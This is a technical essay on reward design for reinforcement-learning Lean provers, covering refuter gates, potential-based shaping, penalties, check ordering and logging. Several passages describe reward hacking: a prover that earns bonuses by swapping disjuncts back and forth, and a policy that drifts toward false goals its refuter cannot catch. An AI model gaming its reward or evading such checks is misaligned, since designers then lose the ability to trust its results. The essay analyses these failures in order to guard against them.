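Only a refutation that Lean has checked should override the critic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 goals are false, and a language model judging them rejects 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It rejects 180 false goals and 35 true ones, so 16% of its rejections are wrong. If each rejection sets the reward to 0, the policy learns to avoid 35 sound steps.

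Everything short of a checked refutation, such as a timeout or a failed call to `omega`, leaves the goal unresolved.

The refuted goal may also result from an earlier mistake. Suppose the prover replaces y² > x² with y > x² and then rewrites that as y − x² > 0. The refuter examines only the last goal and finds the counterexample x = 2, y = 3. These values also refute y > x², so the goal was already false before the rewrite. They don't refute y² > x², since 9 > 4. Because the original theorem is true, the replacement was the step that made the goal unprovable.

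A pipeline can do this check with little compute by substituting the counterexample into the earlier goals. If Lean has a proof of the latest goal that the values don't refute, the next tactic introduced the error. Without a proof, that goal might be false for other values. If the counterexample refutes the theorem itself, no tactic introduced the error, and the theorem should be removed from the training set.

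### What to pay for a refuted goal

The simplest gate gives a refuted goal a reward of zero, but the effect depends on the reward scale. In Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, a proof five levels deep earns −5, so a zero for a refuted goal would exceed the reward for most finished proofs. A gate there would have to give a refuted goal less than the deepest proof earns.

Zero is also not neutral on Kim and Yun's reward scale. An accepted tactic in a failed proof gets −0.05, so giving zero to a step that leads to a false goal would reward it more than a sound step. Timeouts already have this effect. If Lean takes longer than 15 seconds to check a proof, every tactic in the proof gets 0, which is more than it would get if Lean had finished and found an error.

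With GRPO, a reward of 0 counts against a plan only if other plans for the same theorem do better. Li and colleagues sample eight plans per theorem. If one earns 0.54 and the other seven earn 0, the average is 0.07 and the seven fall slightly below it. If all eight earn 0, the researchers drop the group, so the policy learns nothing from theorems where it always proposes a false lemma.

Penalizing refuted goals can discourage necessary risks. Suppose the prover must choose a witness for a "there is" goal, and its choice is right 30% of the time. If a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, trying a witness earns 0.3 on average. With a penalty of 0.5 for a refuted goal, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, and the policy does better by rewriting the goal in harmless ways that earn 0. A penalty also widens the gap in reward between a refuted goal and an unresolved one, so the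 policy gains more by rewriting a false goal into a form the refuter can't refute.

The size of the penalty may matter less than whether there is one. Kim and Yun compared penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 for tactics from the first Lean error onward, keeping the penalty for earlier tactics at 0.05. With 64 attempts per problem, both versions solved 59.2% of MiniF2F, and they solved 19.0% and 18.6% of ProofNet, respectively. A penalty for false goals could behave differently from these penalties for Lean errors.

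Ending the attempt at a refuted goal saves the time the prover would spend on a dead end. In a tree search, the prover should close only the branch with the refuted goal, because the theorem may have a proof elsewhere. If each tactic carries a penalty, the prover can also come to favor ending attempts early. With a penalty of 1 per tactic, an attempt that ends at a false goal after two tactics has a total penalty of 2, while a proof of twelve tactics has a total penalty of 12. The reward for finishing a proof has to be large enough that the proof still scores higher.

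A designer might discount the critic's score for goals that the refuter leaves unresolved. For example, if 15% of the goals that survive the refuter are false, every surviving score could be multiplied by 0.85, so that 0.8 becomes 0.68. This uniform discount doesn't change the order of the unresolved goals, and if the critic already allows for the chance that a goal is false, the discount counts that chance twice. A larger discount for goals that the refuter can't test would change the order, but it would steer the policy away from subjects such as real analysis.

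On a scale from 0 to 1, the most defensible choice is to give refuted goals 0, close their branches, and leave the critic's score for unresolved goals unchanged until measurements justify a discount. A score of 0 also does less harm than a negative one when the pipeline attributes the error to the wrong step, because a harmless rewrite of an already false goal then loses a reward but isn't penalized.

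### Bonuses and potential-based shaping

These values still have to be converted into rewards for individual steps. One option is to give a bonus whenever the value rises and no penalty when it falls. A prover can exploit this without making progress on the first goal. If the critic scores ⊢ Q ∨ R at 0.5 and ⊢ R ∨ Q at 0.6, swapping the two sides earns 0.1 and swapping them back brings no penalty, so ten rounds earn as much as a finished proof.

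In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a bonus of this kind on agents that had to find their way across a small grid. In 20 runs, none of the agents learned the task.

Potential-based shaping, the standard defence, subtracts as much reward when the score Φ, called the potential, falls as it adds when Φ rises. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this preserves the optimal policy and that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the task. They trace several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lack this form.

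Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee holds only if the potential of the last state is zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit. Suppose an attempt starts at a goal scored 0.3 and moves to a false goal scored 0.8, with no discounting. The step adds 0.5 to the reward. If the attempt ends there and the designer sets the final potential to zero, the policy loses 0.8, for a total of −0.3. Every attempt from that start has the same −0.3 added to it, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If a timeout skips the reset, the policy keeps the 0.5.

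Keeping the critic's reward after a timeout can favor a bad route over a good one. In an invented example, both routes start at a critic score of 0.3. The bad route always times out on the false goal scored 0.8. The good route finishes the proof in 20% of attempts, for a reward of 1, and otherwise times out on a true goal scored 0.4.

| Potential at the end of an attempt | Average for the false route | Average for the true route |
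|---|---|---|
| Zero only for finished proofs | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Zero for every ending | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Zero for finished proofs and refuted goals | −0.3, or 0.5 if the refuter misses the false goal | 0.22 |

Resetting the potential at every ending is safest, but it removes much of the signal that the designer wanted. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only other reward is for reaching the goal, all attempts that miss it then have the same total return. So if GRPO scores whole attempts, it still learns nothing from a theorem on which every attempt fails. The same paper gives up the reset to speed up learning.

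The last row of the table is a compromise of this kind. It preserves differences among failed attempts, so an attempt that gets close to a proof can score higher than one that doesn't. It also loses the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, because the policy keeps the score of any false goal that the refuter misses.

Discounting reduces the retained reward, but not by much in a short proof. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their time limit of 324 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, only 4% of it remained. With the same factor, 90% would remain after ten tactics.

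### Charging the step that lost provability

Even with a full reset, a training method that scores each tactic separately penalizes the last tactic for a false goal, whichever tactic caused it. A gate moves the penalty to the tactic that caused the false goal. In the earlier example, `left` earned 0.3 and `right` earned 0.25. If a refuter finds the counterexample immediately and sets the potential of ⊢ Q to 0, `left` earns −0.5 and `right` still earns 0.25.

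The total reward is wrong if the verdict arrives late and the pipeline changes only the later rewards. Suppose `left` has already received a reward of 0.3 when the refuter sets the potential of ⊢ Q to 0. The next tactic then starts from a potential of 0 instead of 0.8, so no later reward cancels the 0.3. The pipeline should either wait for the verdicts and compute all of an attempt's rewards together, or recompute those it has already assigned.

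Shaping corrects the critic more slowly without a gate. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. A score of 0.8 for a false goal is therefore an optimistic initial estimate that the policy has to unlearn through failed attempts. This can take a long time on theorems where almost every attempt fails.

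When scores are negative, giving refuted goals a potential of 0 can reward mistakes. On NanoProof's scale, a goal might have a predicted value of −5. If that value were used as its potential, a step from this goal to a refuted one would earn 0 − (−5) = 5. The total for the attempt would still be correct, but a method that learns from single steps would receive a large reward for the mistake.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar observed the same effect in a maze where touching lava ends the attempt. The agent's potential was the negative of its straight-line distance from the exit, and it was set to zero at both the exit and the lava. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without it. A potential between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because a step to a refuted goal then can't earn a positive reward.

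A designer can't use the potential to make a refuted goal worse than an ordinary failure. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that shaping needs the same potential at every terminal state, good or bad. The penalty has to be a separate reward, which changes the training objective. Suppose one policy proves half its theorems and ends at refuted goals on the rest, and another proves 45% and never reaches a refuted goal. With a reward of 1 for each proof and a penalty of 0.2 for each refuted goal, the first averages 0.40 and the second 0.45, so training favors the second policy even though it proves fewer theorems.

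### False goals that survive the gate

False goals that the refuter misses can still earn reward. Suppose 30% of 1,000 goals are false and the refuter detects 60% of the false ones. It removes 180, which leaves 120 false goals among 820 survivors. The gate has roughly halved the share of false goals, from 30% to 14.6%.

False goals that are hard to refute are more likely to survive, though. Suppose 180 of the 300 false goals are easy to refute, with a 90% detection rate, and the other 120 are hard, with a 15% rate. Overall detection is still 60%, but 102 of the 120 surviving false goals are hard ones.

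Training then rewards the policy for reaching goals that survive refutation and score high. The policy might move from false claims about small integers to false claims whose first counterexample is in the thousands, or to statements about real numbers that the refuter can't evaluate. If the policy still reaches 300 false goals per 1,000, but 240 of them are now hard to refute, the refuter detects only 90. The share of false goals among the survivors rises to 210 out of 910, or 23.1%, although neither the refuter nor the total number of false goals has changed.

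This is a prediction about how such training could go wrong, and nobody appears to have measured it in a prover. Li and colleagues' results don't rule it out, since their failure rates count only the false lemmas that quickcheck found. For the same reason, a falling refutation rate during training could mean either that the policy proposes fewer false goals or that its false goals are harder to refute.

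A second, stronger refuter can separate the two. The designer takes a random sample of the unresolved goals that earned a high reward and tries to refute each one, either with far more time or with a prover that attempts the negation. If this refutes 10 of 200 goals early in training and 40 of 200 later, the policy has probably learned to produce false goals that the first refuter misses. The share refuted is only a lower limit on the share that are false, but an increase is a clear warning. The designer can also add the new counterexamples to the store that the first refuter checks.

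### Order and cost of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, and each later one should receive only the goals that are still unresolved:

| Order | Check | Goals to send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skip the refuter if the step preserves provability | Goals from rewriting, exhaustive case splits and similar steps |
| 2 | Try stored counterexamples | All remaining goals that Lean can evaluate |
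| 3 | Try small values, then random ones | The same goals |
| 4 | Run a decision procedure | Goals within its complete range |
| 5 | Run a model finder or an SMT solver with a time limit | Goals about functions, finite structures or nonlinear arithmetic |
| 6 | Try to prove the negation | High-scoring goals and newly stated lemmas |

The first row assumes that the parent goal isn't already known to be false. If the parent is known to be false, the new goals get the same verdict. Decision procedures are also worth running early because they can prove goals as well as refute them, and a proof replaces the critic's score with a 1.

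The last check takes most of the time. Suppose random testing takes 0.1 seconds per goal and an attempt to prove the negation takes 60 seconds. Testing 1,000 goals takes under two minutes. If it refutes 120 of them, trying to disprove the other 880 takes almost 15 hours, while trying only the 200 with the highest scores takes a little over three. Most of the false goals that would have earned large rewards are among those 200.

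Slow checks can also delay a training step. Li and colleagues trained on 64 theorems per step with eight plans each, or 512 plans in total. Their finished prover uses a service that runs up to 512 checks at once and stops any check that runs longer than 300 seconds. If training used a similar service and each plan needed one check, one slow check could delay the step by five minutes.

Short time limits reduce the delay but can cut off checks that would have succeeded. Kim and Yun, who count a timeout as a failed proof, compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for Lean's check. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often took longer. A three-verdict rule is less sensitive to the limit because a timeout leaves the critic's score in place, but a refuter that usually times out will rarely change that score.

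### What to log

A designer will need to recompute rewards after finding an error in the gate, and the logs have to make that possible. For each step, they should contain:

- the goals before and after the tactic as complete Lean statements, with local definitions and shared metavariables;
- the critic's score and the version of the critic that produced it;
- the verdict, the tool behind it, the time it took, and the counterexample or proof that Lean checked;
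- for an unresolved goal, the reason, such as a timeout, an unsupported goal, or the number of samples that met the hypotheses;
- the reward for the step, how the attempt ended, and the final potential.

If the reason for an unresolved verdict isn't recorded, a goal that passed 1,000 meaningful tests looks the same as one that the tester couldn't evaluate. If the tester couldn't evaluate most of the high-scoring goals, the gate has little effect. How an attempt ended also matters, because a missing reset at a timeout causes no error. The only sign is a policy that collects large rewards without finishing more proofs.

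### The case against a gate

A gate uses computing time that could go to more proof attempts. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on how many false goals the policy produces. If 2% of the goals are false and the refuter detects 60% of them, testing 1,000 goals removes 12 and lowers the share of false goals from 2% to 0.8%. The null result from TLA+, where attempts to prove negations exposed no error that other checks had missed, suggests that some systems would gain similarly little from a gate. Trying to refute a few hundred of the policy's own high-scoring goals before training would show whether this is true of a new prover.

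Zero is also a crude reward for a plan that is nearly right. Goedel-Architect's false lemma about power functions needed only the extra condition f(1) = 1, but a gate would give it the same 0 as a meaningless lemma. Goedel-Code-Prover discards a plan with nine true lemmas and one false one, although the nine may be worth keeping. It would be better to withhold the reward, return the counterexample to the model, and reward the repaired plan if it survives refutation. This preserves the useful work without rewarding false lemmas, but it takes more attempts per theorem.

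A gate is unnecessary if the critic's score isn't part of the policy's reward, as in NanoProof. A designer who can get enough finished proofs from easier theorems may choose to waste some search time on false goals rather than build and audit a gate.
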